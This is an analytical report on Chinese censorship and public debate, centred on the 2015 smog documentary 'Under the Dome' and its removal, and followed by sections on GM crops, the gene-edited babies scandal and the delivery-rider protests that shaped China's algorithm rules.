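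For the most part, the danger of smog could be discussed openly. The environment ministry announced that only eight of the 74 cities it monitored had met national standards in 2014, up from three in 2013 (China-US Focus' *Media Report* (2015)). But censors could still suppress an overall judgement. The February order told websites to delete state media reports on a study by a Shanghai think tank that ranked Beijing second worst of 40 world cities for its environment and called it "barely suitable" for living (China Digital Times' *Smog Makes Beijing "Barely Suitable" for Life* (2014)).

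Rival measurements also remained unwelcome. On 10 November 2014, as world leaders gathered in Beijing for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, an app with six million downloads stopped showing the embassy's readings on official orders, which its developer told AFP came from the city government. Bloomberg (2014) reported that Xi told the visiting leaders he had been checking the pollution every morning.

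Journalists could blame some local officials but not others. In mid-February 2014 state media criticised Beijing's city government for failing to respond to heavy smog (Dialogue Earth, *Chinese media asks why Beijing officials broke air pollution promises*, 2014). CCTV's finance channel then told the city on Weibo not to "hide behind the thick smog", but the posts soon disappeared. Employees said the posts had infuriated the mayor, and that as a result the channel had fired an editor and CCTV could no longer cover smog in the capital (Levin, *In Beijing, Complaints About Smog Grow Louder and Retaliation Grows Swifter*, 2014). CCTV could still report on smog in neighbouring Hebei province. Bargaining between officials of unequal influence explains this better than a national limit on bad news.

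In January 2013 criticism of national policy extended to the growth model, but the newspapers quoted from that week did not blame the party's leaders. A year later officials were steering the argument away from government altogether. On 25 February 2014 the State Council Information Office asked websites to promote a *Hebei Daily* article arguing that everyone enjoyed the benefits of modern life and so shared responsibility for the smog. China Digital Times published the leaked instruction.

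Independent organisers could collect readings in small groups but had little success holding governments to account. That February Li Guixin, a resident of Shijiazhuang, sued the city's environmental bureau for 10,000 yuan to cover masks, an air purifier and a treadmill. Li's lawyer said the provincial and municipal courts had both refused the case, although a local newspaper was able to report on it.

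The authorities still forbade protests, even by one person. In May 2013 officials in Chengdu made a Saturday a working day and sent police onto the streets to prevent a demonstration against an oil refinery. In February 2014 a Weibo post reported that police in central Beijing had taken away an artist, Du Xia, for protesting against the smog, but the post disappeared within hours.

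## "Under the Dome", 2015, and what followed

By the end of 2014 Chinese newspapers could print how dirty the air was and blame factories, some local governments and even the country's growth model. On 28 February 2015 Chai Jing, a former television reporter, released "Under the Dome", a film in which she asked why a government with strict pollution laws failed to enforce them. Video sites deleted it six days later, but the government's campaign against pollution continued for the next decade.

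### What the film argued

Chai, who was 39, had made her name at the state broadcaster CCTV, where she covered SARS, the 2008 Sichuan earthquake and coal-mine accidents, according to China Daily's *Minister expected to face questions in wake of smog documentary* (2015). Her daughter was born with a benign tumour and needed immediate surgery. Chai left CCTV and spent a year investigating the smog, which she said had forced her to keep the child indoors for half of 2014. Dialogue Earth's *China documentary on smog becomes an instant internet sensation* reports that the film cost one million yuan (about $160,000), which Chai paid from the royalties of a bestselling memoir.

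"Under the Dome" is a 104-minute lecture in which Chai presents charts on a stage, with breaks for interviews, cartoons and reports from polluted places. She attributes 60% of China's air pollution to burning coal and oil, and says that in 2013 China burned more coal than all other countries combined.

Much of the film concerns enforcement. Officials from the environment ministry admit on camera that they cannot control the companies they are meant to regulate. Some of these are private, but the most powerful are state-owned oil, gas and steel companies. In *A Chinese Environmental Call to Arms Goes Viral and Then Not*, Economy singles out Chai's effort to find out why Beijing's pollution peaked late at night, when few people were driving. Chai traced the peaks to trucks. Almost nobody she interviewed accepted responsibility, because the power to act always seemed to lie with someone else.

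Chai called for stricter enforcement and more competition in the energy business, and described both as in line with the government's own reforms. She also urged viewers to report polluters by calling 12369, an official hotline. In the film she calls it herself to complain about a smoky restaurant and fumes at a petrol station. Ma Jun, who runs an environmental research institute in Beijing, told Michigan Public (2015) that the authorities had allowed such a hard-hitting film partly because its "positive direction" gave people hope.

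Chai's friend Yuan Ling, an investigative journalist, said that a longer version of the film had blamed the smog on China's political system and development model, and had argued that both would have to change. Chai cut that part, according to *China blocks web access to documentary on nation’s air pollution*, Edward Wong's *New York Times* report, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Edwards (2015), in *300 million clicks*, criticises her for not acknowledging the one-party state behind the powerful companies. Yet *China’s environmental challenges* finds that the film clearly puts most of the blame on the central government, because it had not enforced its own laws.

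A viewer could reasonably conclude that the ministry needed more power over companies such as Sinopec, the state oil giant, and many officials would have agreed. But it was also reasonable to ask who had left the ministry so weak.

The story about Chai's daughter was the part of the film most open to criticism. Critics said it was unscientific to connect the tumour with smog. Edwards also doubts Chai's claim that she had not understood what she was breathing in January 2013, because she had been reporting on the environment since 2004. These criticisms hardly affect the film's argument about enforcement, which rests on the officials' own words.

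### 28 February to 7 March

Chai released the film on a Saturday on the *People's Daily* website, which also published an interview with her. Commercial video sites carried it the same day. Chen Jining, a university president whom the leadership had named environment minister the day before, watched it that night and sent her a message of thanks, according to Shine's *New environment minister praises former reporter's smog documentary*. The first leaked order against the film, also dated that Saturday, required all media to stop promoting it and to regulate online discussion of it.

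The order had little visible effect on the media at first. On Sunday 1 March, Chen praised the film at his first press conference. China Development Brief's *Minister of Environmental Protection doesn’t feel pressured by Chai Jing* records that he conceded officials had not properly implemented environmental laws in the past and said the ministry welcomed public criticism. On Monday, shares in some makers of anti-pollution equipment rose to the stock exchange's trading limits.

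The mood changed on Tuesday 3 March, when Shanghai's newsrooms received a notice to stop all coverage of the film and of Chai, including interviews and commentary on related matters. Websites had to take down special features about the film or make them harder to find. The notice, published by China Digital Times, gave the approaching Two Sessions as its reason. The media were to create a favourable atmosphere for the delegates' discussions and keep sensitive topics from the internet and society from diluting news of the meetings.

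The notice also stopped reports of what certain departments and organisations had said about the film. This presumably covered the environment minister's praise and the oil industry's complaints. Censors were to block and delete posts on forums, blogs, Weibo and WeChat that used the film to question or attack the government. The notice did not order anyone to delete the film.

People could still watch *Under the Dome* for the next two days, but video sites could not show it on their home pages. Editors at the *Global Times* had to drop articles attacking the film as well as articles defending it. A Shanghai reporter who had posted one of the orders on Weibo was suspended, according to China Digital Times' *Sensitive Words* (2015).

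On Thursday 5 March the national legislature opened its annual session. By Friday morning the *People's Daily* website had deleted its promotion of the film and the interview. An order issued that day required video sites to delete the film and control comments about it. It also reminded media employees to register their personal Weibo and WeChat accounts, and threatened severe punishment for posts that broke the rules, according to China Digital Times. By evening the links on Youku and Tencent had stopped working. That day Xi Jinping told a group of lawmakers that the government would punish polluters "with an iron hand".

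On Saturday 7 March Chen, the environment minister, gave an hour-long press conference at the legislature. Organisers of such events usually approve the questions beforehand. Journalists asked about a dozen questions, none about the film he had praised six days earlier, and he ignored reporters who pursued him afterwards (Sonmez, *Smog documentary by journalist Chai Jing blocked by China*).

Censors did not suppress every mention of what had happened. On 9 March China Digital Times found that Weibo had blocked searches for the film's title, and for "smog" together with "APEC", the summit for which Beijing had closed factories to clear the sky. But a search for Chai's name still worked. The first result was a post about the film's disappearance by a magazine, which asked in a hashtag whether the film had been banned.

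Reports of the film's audience vary widely. Dialogue Earth gives 75 million clicks on the first day and more than 200 million two days later, while Bodeen (2015) reported 175 million after two days. Estimates for the whole week range from 200 million to 300 million. Edwards points out that these figures count clicks rather than viewers, and that nobody knows how many people watched to the end. The audience was still enormous for a serious film. By comparison, the second season of the American drama "House of Cards" had about 20 million clicks in its first week in China.

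### The posts that censors deleted first

Matthew Auer of Bates College and King-wa Fu of the University of Hong Kong studied what happened to ordinary users during the same week. They used Weiboscope, the Hong Kong project that tracks deletions, which was following 350,000 popular Weibo accounts. The data attached to each post showed whether censors had removed it and when. Censors acted against hundreds of users on 1 and 2 March, while state media were still promoting the film, according to *Social-media messages in China censored, new research reveals* (2015).

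The two main groups of deleted posts were photographs of people protesting against pollution and written posts that condemned the situation and mentioned the state. Some of the protesters held placards asking the government to reduce the haze, and the researchers thought the censors objected to the demonstration rather than the placards' message. Auer and Fu also found many deleted posts that were only sarcastic or mildly critical, a kind that Auer said censors often leave alone.

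The photographs fit King and colleagues' finding that censors concentrate on collective action. The written posts are harder to reconcile with it, since many seem to have criticised the state without calling on anyone to gather. But published descriptions of the study do not include the share of critical posts that censors deleted, or how often they deleted posts praising the government, so nobody can compare its results directly with King and colleagues' deletion rates. Hundreds of deletions are also few compared with the nearly 300 million mentions of the film on Weibo, although the researchers could see only a sample of accounts.

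According to Bates College's *China's social-media censors quicker than previously thought, Auer's research reveals* (2015), the deletions began before officials had issued their first directive about the film. This is probably wrong. The deletions did begin before the orders of 3 March, but China Digital Times published an order dated 28 February instructing the media to regulate online opinion.

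If the order only leaked on 28 February, officials must have issued it by then, which makes the claim even less likely. The claim can be right only if the date is wrong for some other reason or the order is not genuine. This does not affect Auer and Fu's main finding, that censors were deleting users' posts several days before they removed the film.

Auer also said there was evidence that the authorities had used the online discussion to choose people to arrest. Auer had seen European press reports that identified some of those arrested, including people in the deleted photographs. That is weaker evidence than the deletions, because police could have identified the protesters on the street without looking at Weibo.

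### Why the film disappeared

The official reason was the Two Sessions, which explains the timing of the 3 March notice well. Dialogue Earth also noted that the mainstream media generally reported less on air pollution during that year's meetings. But the premier had declared war on pollution at the 2014 meetings, so smog could be discussed there.

Economy said at the time that if officials only wanted to keep attention on the Two Sessions, the film should be back online by the middle of March. It did not return, and in September Edwards could still find it only on YouTube, which China blocks. The Two Sessions therefore explain why officials restricted coverage when they did, but not why they kept the film banned.

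Rivalry within the government is another possible explanation. Chai's film supported the environment ministry's case for more power over state companies, and she clearly had help from sympathetic officials. More than 20 officials appear in the film, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In China, documentary film on air pollution quickly goes viral* (2015). Chai also sent her research to the legislators revising the air pollution law and to a team planning oil and gas industry reforms, and both replied.

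Some people in the oil industry opposed the film. Wan Zhanxiang, a senior engineer at Sinopec, wrote that Chai might not have enough brains or knowledge, and that her solutions were old-fashioned European and American ideas. Some of the people Chai thanked in the credits, who included government employees, said they had come under pressure because the public now thought they supported her.

Edwards compares the film with "River Elegy", a 1988 television series that supported the market reforms of Zhao Ziyang, then the party's general secretary. Hardliners later blamed the series for helping to cause the 1989 protests, and three of its writers fled the country. Edwards thinks the support for "Under the Dome" and its later removal probably reflected a similar struggle between factions. Isabel Hilton, whom Edwards cites, suspected instead that the government had planned the episode to win support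 for policies it had already prepared. Edwards doubts this, because policies against smog were already popular and the film might lead people to question China's whole development model.

The evidence for a struggle is good on who supported and opposed the film, but poor on the decision to delete it, because nobody has shown that Sinopec or any other company asked the propaganda department to act. The media were ordered to stop reporting comments from government departments, and *Global Times* editors had to drop articles on both sides, which suggests that officials wanted to end the argument more than they wanted the oil companies to win it. Yuan Ling also rejected the idea that the ministry had used the film to lobby the Two Sessions, calling it a "conspiracy theory" and saying that it would have been too risky. Economy suggests more simply that Chen, the minister, was new to politics and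 may have praised the film before he knew what the leadership thought.

The size of the audience probably mattered more. Zhan Jiang, a journalism professor in Beijing, told the *New York Times* that officials had waited through the week "to see what would happen". This fits the sequence of orders, in which officials first told the media not to promote the film, then not to report on it, and finally told video sites to delete it. If fewer people had watched, officials might have stopped after the first order.

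Some officials may also have feared protests. In *'Under the Dome' pollution documentary blocked on Chinese websites*, Gan reported messages calling for rallies against local pollution on the weekend of 7 and 8 March, although not all of them could be verified. The video sites deleted the film on Friday 6 March. Chai had asked people to complain individually through an official hotline, but censors had been removing photographs of demonstrations since the beginning of the week, so they evidently connected the film with protests.

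These causes probably worked together. The Two Sessions made officials less tolerant of any large public argument, and the film was popular enough to start one. The prospect of protests then gave them a reason to delete the film instead of just hiding it. Fear of renewed argument would also explain why they did not restore it after the meetings. No leaked document states these later reasons, so this account remains an inference from the timing.

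The effort to censor "Under the Dome" was unusually large for a single film. Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin Issue No. 111 January 2016* (2016) analysed 75 leaked directives from 2015 that ordered deletions or other restrictions, and five of them concerned the film. But the film's fame may have given people more reason to leak the orders against it.

### Smog as a subject after the film

Smog itself remained a permitted subject. On 15 March, at the end of the Two Sessions, a foreign reporter asked Premier Li Keqiang about the government's struggle to clean up the environment. Li admitted that progress "still falls far short of the expectation of the people" and that enforcement was weak, but did not mention the film, according to Grist's *This viral documentary could actually force China to clean up its act*. The state-run *China Daily* illustrated its report of Li's remarks with a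 picture from the film.

The head of a European Union project at the environment ministry, writing for Dialogue Earth on 20 March, took that picture as a sign that state media could mention the film again. But *China Daily* is an English-language paper with many foreign readers, so its choice of picture is weak evidence of what Chinese-language editors could do. The project head also called the official response remarkably relaxed by Chinese standards, and thought it was a signal to journalists and civil society that they could join the fight against pollution. Environmental groups had been able to take polluters to court since January 2015. The project head had also discussed the film live on Chinese radio, but the recording went offline a day later.

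The authorities were much less tolerant of street protesters. On Sunday 8 March, about seven people held up signs in Xi'an, a large city in north-western China. One sign read "Smog causes cancer, everyone suffers", and another said that cleaning up the smog was the government's responsibility. Police detained two of the protesters, Feng Honglian and Zhang Hui. The day before, the environment minister had promised to guarantee the public's right to supervise the fight against pollution, as Phillips (2015) reported in *China Arrests Anti-Smog Campaigners*.

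Police released both on Monday. An activist group credited their release to public pressure in China and abroad (Chappell, 2015, *Anti-Smog Film Is Pulled In China; Protesters Reportedly Detained*). Feng said the police had accused her of slandering Xi in a satirical picture. In a message to supporters, she said she believed the protest was the real reason and the police had been too embarrassed to say so (Yu, *Two held for pollution protest released, activists say*). The slogan about government responsibility was no more radical than the reply to Chai by Wan, the Sinopec engineer, who had written that every Chinese person helped to make smog but that controlling it was the government's job.

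In December 2016 more than 20 cities, mostly in northern China, declared red alerts, the highest level of warning, according to BOFIT's *Chinese smog alerts and other pollution problems back in the news* (2017). Smog was also severe in Chengdu, in the south-west, where many people blamed a petrochemical plant. On 10 December the authorities closed the city's main square after social media posts called for a protest there. The next evening a group of artists walked through the centre in face masks and sat down in a small plaza. One of them told the BBC that there was no rule against walking in masks. Police took away eight artists and at least one passer-by, questioned them for five hours and let them go, according to the BBC's *The artist protesters in a polluted city on edge* (2016).

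News of the detentions spread online, and many people sympathised with the artists. On the Tuesday the *People's Daily* acknowledged that air quality was the most discussed subject in Chengdu, but it defended the local government. In Xi'an that week, art students put masks on 800 stone lions on their campus, and the college said it would not stop them as long as they did no damage. The two groups may have been treated differently because the students stayed on private ground, while the artists sat in a public place the day after a call to protest.

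Officials also tried to control warnings and measurements. On 5 January 2017, a provincial environmental bureau called the makers of Air Matters, a phone app, and told them not to display readings above 500, the top of the official scale. One of the app's engineers described the conversation in Sixth Tone's *Government Orders Chinese Air Quality App to Limit Readings*. The order prevented users from seeing how far pollution exceeded the scale, though they could still tell that the air was dangerous.

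On 17 January the China Meteorological Administration ordered local weather bureaus to "immediately stop issuing smog alerts". An official told The Paper that weather and environmental bureaus often published conflicting information about smog and would set up a joint system, as DW's *China's local forecasters to stop smog alerts* (2017) reports. Many people suspected the aim was to suppress bad news. The weather bureaus could still issue alerts for "fog" when visibility fell below ten kilometres, according to Terra Daily's *China tells local meteorological bureaus to stop smog alerts* (2017).

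Conflicting warnings can confuse people, so the official reason is plausible. But the order took effect in the middle of a smoggy winter, before the joint system existed or anyone had decided which department would run it, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s local weather bureaus ordered to stop issuing smog warnings*. Officials who only wanted consistent warnings could have waited until the new system was ready. People could still look up the environment ministry's hourly readings.

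On the five limits, the film's six days online compare as follows with the two years after its removal.

| Limit | 28 February to 6 March 2015 | To January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard itself | Open, with state media promoting the film until 3 March | Open, but without the film and with limits on local alerts and extreme readings |
| Local blame | Open: Chai questioned local officials on camera | Partly open: the *People's Daily* acknowledged complaints in Chengdu but defended the city |
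| Central blame | Open for a weak ministry and state companies; censors deleted posts that condemned the state | The premier admitted slow progress; orders against attacks on the government had no known end |
| Independent organisers | Chai could reach a vast audience, with help from officials | Environmental groups could sue polluters; nobody released a comparable film |
| Collective action | Censors deleted photographs of protests | Police briefly detained protesters in Xi'an and Chengdu |

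### Chai Jing abroad

The authorities are not known to have charged Chai with any crime, but she disappeared from public view in China. Soon after the film's removal, she moved to Barcelona with her family and lived quietly for years. In August 2023 she reappeared on YouTube with a six-part series about jihadist terrorism. Chinese platforms removed even the trailer, according to Dang's *Chinese eco-warrior reporter Chai Jing back in the censorship spotlight*. Terrorism has little to do with smog, so the censors may have objected more to Chai than to the subject, although terrorism is also sensitive in China.

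She then started a fortnightly programme. By April 2025 her channel had more than 850,000 subscribers (Michigan Public, 2025), even though people in China need special software to watch it. In 2026 she published an interview with Hsu Tsung-mao, a Taiwanese journalist who was wounded in the head near Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989 (Lingua Sinica, *Thirty-Seven Years On, a Wound That Never Closed*). Jiang Yanyong, the surgeon who exposed the SARS cover-up, had also later spoken about the Tiananmen killings, but he was still in China, and the authorities detained him for it.

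### Cleaner air, and the film's part in it

Beijing's air improved greatly after 2013. The city's average PM2.5 that year was 89.5 micrograms per cubic metre. It fell to 58 in 2017 and 42 in 2019, according to *The measures of China's air pollution* and Lee's *Beijing's Fine Dust Concentration Decreases by More Than 17%*. In 2025 it was 27.0, the first year below 30, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Records Blue Skies on 95.3% of Days in 2025* (2026). The city counted 58 days of heavy pollution in 2013 and one in 2025, and its officials declared a major victory, according to The Star's *Chinese capital Beijing declares major victory against air pollution* (2026).

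These are official figures, but they come from the automated monitoring system that made it harder for local officials to hide pollution. Air quality improved in other cities too, and by the end of 2024 about 74% of Chinese cities met the national standard for PM2.5. In December 2025 the environment ministry proposed a stricter annual limit of 25 micrograms, according to Caixin Global's *China moves to tighten air quality standards as Beijing reports best-ever skies* (2026). Beijing's PM2.5 level in its record year was slightly above that limit.

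It is difficult to show that the film made this happen sooner. The action plan of September 2013 required Beijing to reach 60 micrograms by 2017, and the city did slightly better by shutting its coal-burning power plants and stopping residents of nearby areas from heating their homes with coal. The government had set that target 17 months before "Under the Dome" came out. The law that let environmental groups sue polluters also came before the film. Without the film, the government would still have had a plan, a deadline and a public commitment from the premier.

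The film increased demand for cleaner air. In *Mass media, information and demand for environmental quality*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared repeated surveys of people in Nanjing from shortly before and shortly after the release. The amount people said they would pay for cleaner air rose by 24.9%, or 1,226 yuan per person. They also became more aware of pollution and thought it more dangerous. The results suggested that the effect lasted despite the film's deletion.

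This method can attribute the jump to the film only if nothing else changed at the same time. But the minister's praise and heavy news coverage came within a day or two, so the estimate probably measures the effect of the whole episode. It also comes from one city, and people do not always pay what they tell a researcher they would. Another survey, *Beyond under the dome*, found that people exposed to the documentary saw air pollution as a greater risk, and that those who saw a greater risk were more likely to support policies against it. Worried people may have been more likely to watch the film, so that study cannot establish whether the worry or the viewing came first.

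Greater public demand could have helped the environment ministry in its arguments with state companies, and Chai's research may have influenced the legislators who received it. The premier's promise to enforce the law fully, made nine days after the film's removal, answered one of her main complaints. But none of these studies measured whether the film made inspectors stricter or led companies to cut their emissions faster. The evidence suggests that the film affected public opinion, but the main policies and officials' deadlines for carrying them out were already in place.

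## Disputed technologies: modified crops, gene-edited babies and delivery algorithms

Officials could join the public in condemning smog and poisoned milk because no Chinese leader wanted either. Condemning a danger is harder when it comes from a technology the state is trying to develop, such as AI. Before AI, the leadership had backed genetically modified (GM) crops, gene editing and internet platforms, and each set off a public dispute. People argued about GM crops for years, but censors cut short the argument over gene-edited babies after two days. The dispute over delivery apps ended with new rules for the companies and police action against riders who organised.

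### Genetically modified crops

A GM crop carries genes that scientists have inserted, for example to protect it from insects. Chinese farmers have grown GM cotton since the 1990s with little controversy. But public argument about GM food has grown since 2009, when the agriculture ministry granted safety certificates to pest-resistant rice and a type of GM corn, according to Beijing Review (2014). Opponents feared that the new crops would cross-pollinate with existing plants, with unpredictable results.

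Xi Jinping addressed the dispute in December 2013, at the rural policy conference where he also warned about food safety. He said controversy over such a new technology was unsurprising, but that multinationals would control the market unless China developed its own. China Daily (2014) quoted him as saying, "The study should be bold, but its promotion needs to be careful." Both scientists and their opponents could cite this in their favor. The remarks were not public until autumn 2014, so they cannot have opened the debate.

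By then the best-known opponent was Cui Yongyuan, a former talk-show host at CCTV. He had spent more than one million yuan of his own money on a documentary about GM food, filmed largely in the United States. Three leading web portals released it on 1 March 2014. Within a week it had more than 10,000 comments and 20,000 shares on Weibo, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *China’s Dr. Oz stokes anti-GMO feelings* (2014). Chinese scientists and a professor at the University of California, Davis, said it contained factual errors and mistranslations.

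Cui was also a member of the advisory body that meets during the Two Sessions. On the opening day he accused the agricultural authorities of hiding "whatever information they do not want us to know", and claimed that farmers were growing GM crops illegally in at least 25 provinces (Dialogue Earth's *Former TV star criticises China’s secrecy over GM crops*). That month the agriculture minister, Han Changfu, told reporters that he regularly ate GM food (China Digital Times' *Minister Says He Eats Genetically Modified Food*, 2014).

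Like Chai Jing's "Under the Dome" a year later, Cui's film was made and paid for by a former CCTV presenter and came out just before the Two Sessions. Yet no order against Cui's film has surfaced, and people could still watch it after the meetings had begun. Its smaller audience may explain the difference, because 20,000 shares in a week were unlikely to alarm officials as the hundreds of millions of clicks on Chai's film did. Critics of GM food could also say they were defending China against American seed companies, whereas Chai criticised Chinese companies.

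The government responded in 2014 with a media campaign in favour of GM crops. But Scientific American reported that the certificates for the rice and corn had expired without farmers planting either crop, because officials were wary of strong opposition. China had also suspended approval of an imported GM soybean, citing "low public acceptance", according to two people familiar with the matter. That may have been partly an excuse, since it is an easy reason to give a foreign seed company.

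Opposition continued for years. In December 2016 the government of Heilongjiang, a major farming province, banned GM crops, and campaigners were fighting a state company's plan to buy the Swiss seed producer Syngenta (*Genetic modification will make slow headway in China*). *Experts call for better education and awareness* (Zhang, 2017) reported continuing calls for scientists to do more to explain the technology. Cui was still giving interviews in August 2017, when he said he constantly received death threats. His campaign had at one point also served his business. He had founded an online shop that sold non-GM food at about five times the usual price, and had recently resigned from it, according to The China Project's *Anti-GMO activist says he's receiving death threats* (2017).

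### Did distrust slow the planting?

The journalist Christina Larson called GM food a rare case in which Chinese public opinion had overridden national policy, according to China Digital Times' *Can the Government Sell the People on GMOs?* (2015). Later events partly support this. In 2016, when the only GM crops farmers could legally grow were cotton and papaya, the agriculture ministry promised to bring insect-resistant corn to market within five years, DW reported. By the end of 2017 the ministry had still approved no major GM food or feed crop for planting, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Issues Annual Agricultural Biotechnology Report for China*.

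Besides the public, *Genetic modification will make slow headway in China* blames inconsistent policy and conflicting interests among policymakers. Xi's fear of multinationals gave officials another reason to wait until Chinese companies had seeds of their own to sell.

Policy changed when the leadership became more worried about food supplies. At an economic conference in December 2020, it called for the "orderly promotion" of new seed technology (Caixin Global's *China Signals More Support for Genetically Modified Crops*, 2021). The ministry still moved slowly. In 2023 it set aside about 267,000 hectares for GM corn, less than 1% of the country's corn fields (NDTV's *China Rolls Out Genetically Modified Corn Planting*). That December it licensed 26 companies to produce and sell GM corn and soybean seed in certain provinces (The Star's *China approves seed firms for GMO corn and soybeans*,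 2023).

Planting then grew quickly. In *China ramps up GM corn planting* (Chu and Cao, 2025), analysts and executives expected the area to grow four- or fivefold in a year, to as much as 3.3 million hectares. Miller Magazine's *China’s New Grain Equation* gives a lower figure of 2 million hectares for the 2025/26 season but forecasts more than 5 million for the next. The state is also promoting gene-edited crops, which scientists make by altering a plant's existing DNA. The ministry issued ten safety certificates for them in 2023 and 2024, covering soybeans, corn, wheat and rice, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing Backs Gene-Edited Crops in Major High-Tech Farming Push* (2026). Developers must still complete field trials and obtain several more permits before they can sell the seed.

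More than 14 years passed between the 2009 certificates and the first commercial seed licences. Public distrust probably accounts for a good part of the delay, but nobody can say how much, because officials were also wary of foreign seed companies and both concerns led them to delay. Planting began before the public was convinced, though Chu and Cao list public scepticism among the reasons for its slow start, with tight state controls and mixed trial results. The choice of corn and soybeans as the first crops may have helped, since much of China's corn is fed to animals.

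### He Jiankui and the gene-edited babies

Editing the genes of a human embryo is more controversial than editing a plant, because the child can pass the changes on to later generations. On 25 November 2018, He Jiankui, a biologist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced on YouTube that his team had edited the embryos of twin girls, whose father had HIV, to make the girls resistant to the virus.

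At 10:51 the next morning, the Shenzhen channel of the *People's Daily* website called this a "historic breakthrough" for China. China Media Project's *This Week in China's Media* (2018) describes how Tencent, The Paper and several other sites reposted the report. An international summit on genome editing was due to open in Hong Kong the following day, and a Chinese magazine editor concluded from the timing that the first outlets to report the news had planned their coverage with He Jiankui. The *People's Daily* site later deleted its report, but The Paper's copy stayed online.

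Chinese scientists quickly turned the coverage against the experiment. More than 120 of them signed a letter condemning it. Qiu Zilong, the neuroscientist who wrote the letter, said, "We can only describe such behaviour as crazy," as quoted by Sinocism. On 27 November the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* questioned whether the editing had worked and complained that the authorities that approve such work had released too little information.

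The most detailed account of what happened next is *Publics, Scientists and the State* (Lei, 2021), which draws on Weibo posts and interviews with biologists and journalists. On 28 November, the day He Jiankui spoke at the summit, propaganda officials sent news organisations three successive orders. These required the media to stop producing their own reports and delete "harmful" comments, and web portals and social media platforms to block inappropriate information and play down the scandal. The orders soon reached mainland journalists covering the summit in Hong Kong.

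The first known order imposing restrictions came two days after the *People's Daily* report. Deletions began almost at once, and news organisations afterwards published updates only when the government released information about its investigation.

Lei estimated how many Weibo posts about the scandal were deleted by collecting posts as they appeared and searching for them again in February 2019. The original collection contained 13,469 posts from the ten weeks after the announcement, but the later search found 7,407, so about 45% had apparently disappeared. Of the posts published on 29 November, the day after the orders, between 23% and 27% disappeared. Some users may have deleted their own posts, so these percentages could somewhat overstate the censorship.

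Censors were inconsistent, and sometimes deleted one post but left another with the same content. They often removed posts that criticised the central government, its leaders or the whole system of regulation, as well as links to investigations by *Caixin* and *Sanlian Life Weekly* into how the ethical review had failed. But one of the most heavily censored posts, from the popular science outlet Guokr, explained the experiment and reported what happened at the summit. Censors also removed posts simply for mentioning the scandal in the headline.

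The deletions fit Roberts's account of friction best, because the orders were meant to make the whole subject less visible. Fear of crowds does not explain them, since no protest was expected. If the censors had been protecting only the government's reputation, they could have left Guokr's explanation of the science online. The scandal was embarrassing abroad, and at home many people suspected that the government had funded the research. Officials may have wanted less attention of any kind until they had decided what to say.

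Criticism of He Jiankui was still allowed. On 29 November the health and science ministries and the official scientists' association said they had ordered a halt to the research of those involved, calling the incident "extremely nasty" (BusinessLive's *China orders halt to gene editing after outcry over babies* (2018)). Four days later, with the media orders in force, Caixin Global's *Editing Babies’ Genes and the Pitfalls of Life Sciences Publicity* (2018) criticised him for seeking publicity. Weibo users had made broader criticisms, calling the ethics boards "rubber stamps", and some said the censorship was meant to hide larger failures. The education ministry told universities and their hospitals to review their gene research but asked them to keep the review "low-key", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese education ministry calls on universities and hospitals for ‘low-key’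 review*.

About a year after the announcement, a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. The bioethicists quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Chinese Bioethicists* welcomed the trial but pointed out that no civil or criminal law at the time prohibited the conduct the court condemned, although it broke administrative rules and ethical norms. They also wanted the public to know more about the case than Xinhua had reported.

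The affair led China to speed up legislation on gene editing, according to *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* (Peng, Lv and colleagues, 2022). The Civil Code, in force since January 2021, requires research on human genes and embryos to respect ethics and avoid harming health or the public interest. An amendment to the Criminal Law that took effect in March 2021 made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. In 2024 the science ministry issued a guideline ruling out all clinical research involving heritable gene editing (Center for Genetics and Society, *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’*, 2024).

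### Delivery riders and the algorithm rules

By 2020 about six million people in China delivered meals on electric bikes and scooters, almost all of them for two platforms, Meituan and Ele.me. Algorithms assigned the orders, chose the routes and set the deadlines. As the companies competed on speed, the deadlines grew shorter, and riders who missed them lost money.

In September 2020 *Renwu*, a magazine under a state-owned publisher, printed a long investigation called "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". It described riders who ran red lights and rode against the traffic to avoid fines. One rider saw a bus kill a colleague at a junction and kept going because his own order was late. The article had more than three million views on Weibo within a month. State media covered the issue too, and the CCTV anchor Bai Yansong told the platforms to treat riders as people, not machines.

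The companies responded the day after publication. Meituan gave riders eight more minutes of leeway, and Ele.me added a button that let customers offer to wait five extra minutes. Many critics said Ele.me was passing its responsibility to customers.

*How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) attributes the article's success partly to good timing. A few years earlier, officials had promoted the internet companies as national champions. By late 2020 they thought the companies had become too powerful, and within months they had cancelled the stock market listing of Ant, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. Meituan later received an antitrust fine of about $530 million. Sheehan and Du think it unlikely that an official commissioned the article, but it targeted an industry the government already wanted to discipline.

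The authorities did not show the same tolerance to the riders' organisers. Police had often detained the leaders of riders' strikes in the years before the article appeared. In February 2021 they detained Chen Guojiang, a Beijing rider who ran WeChat groups in which thousands of riders exchanged advice and complaints. He was suspected of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", the same charge that Zhao Lianhai had faced after the milk scandal. A month earlier, an Ele.me rider had set himself on fire over 5,000 yuan in unpaid wages.

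In July 2021 seven agencies, including the market regulator and the CAC, told platforms to judge riders by a "moderate" algorithm rather than the "strictest" one, and to ensure that riders earned at least the minimum wage. On 27 August the CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what an app shows each user. Article 20 of the final rules, which took effect on 1 March 2022, requires companies whose algorithms assign work to protect workers' pay and rest.

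This article is out of place in a regulation mostly about online content. For *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) spoke to advisers who helped draft the rules, and they named the *Renwu* report and the outcry over it as the reason it was included. The advisers are anonymous and spoke after the event, but their account is believable because the CAC had no obvious interest of its own in labour conditions.

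The regulation had older causes. In December 2016 the founder of Toutiao, a popular news app, said it did not need an editor-in-chief because its algorithm gave readers what interested them. The *People's Daily* replied that algorithms made editors more necessary, and in September 2017 its website attacked recommendation algorithms three days in a row. In spring 2018 the CAC blocked new downloads of the app for three weeks. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms as a subject for legislation. China would therefore probably have regulated algorithms even without the debate over delivery riders, but the rules would probably not have included Article 20.

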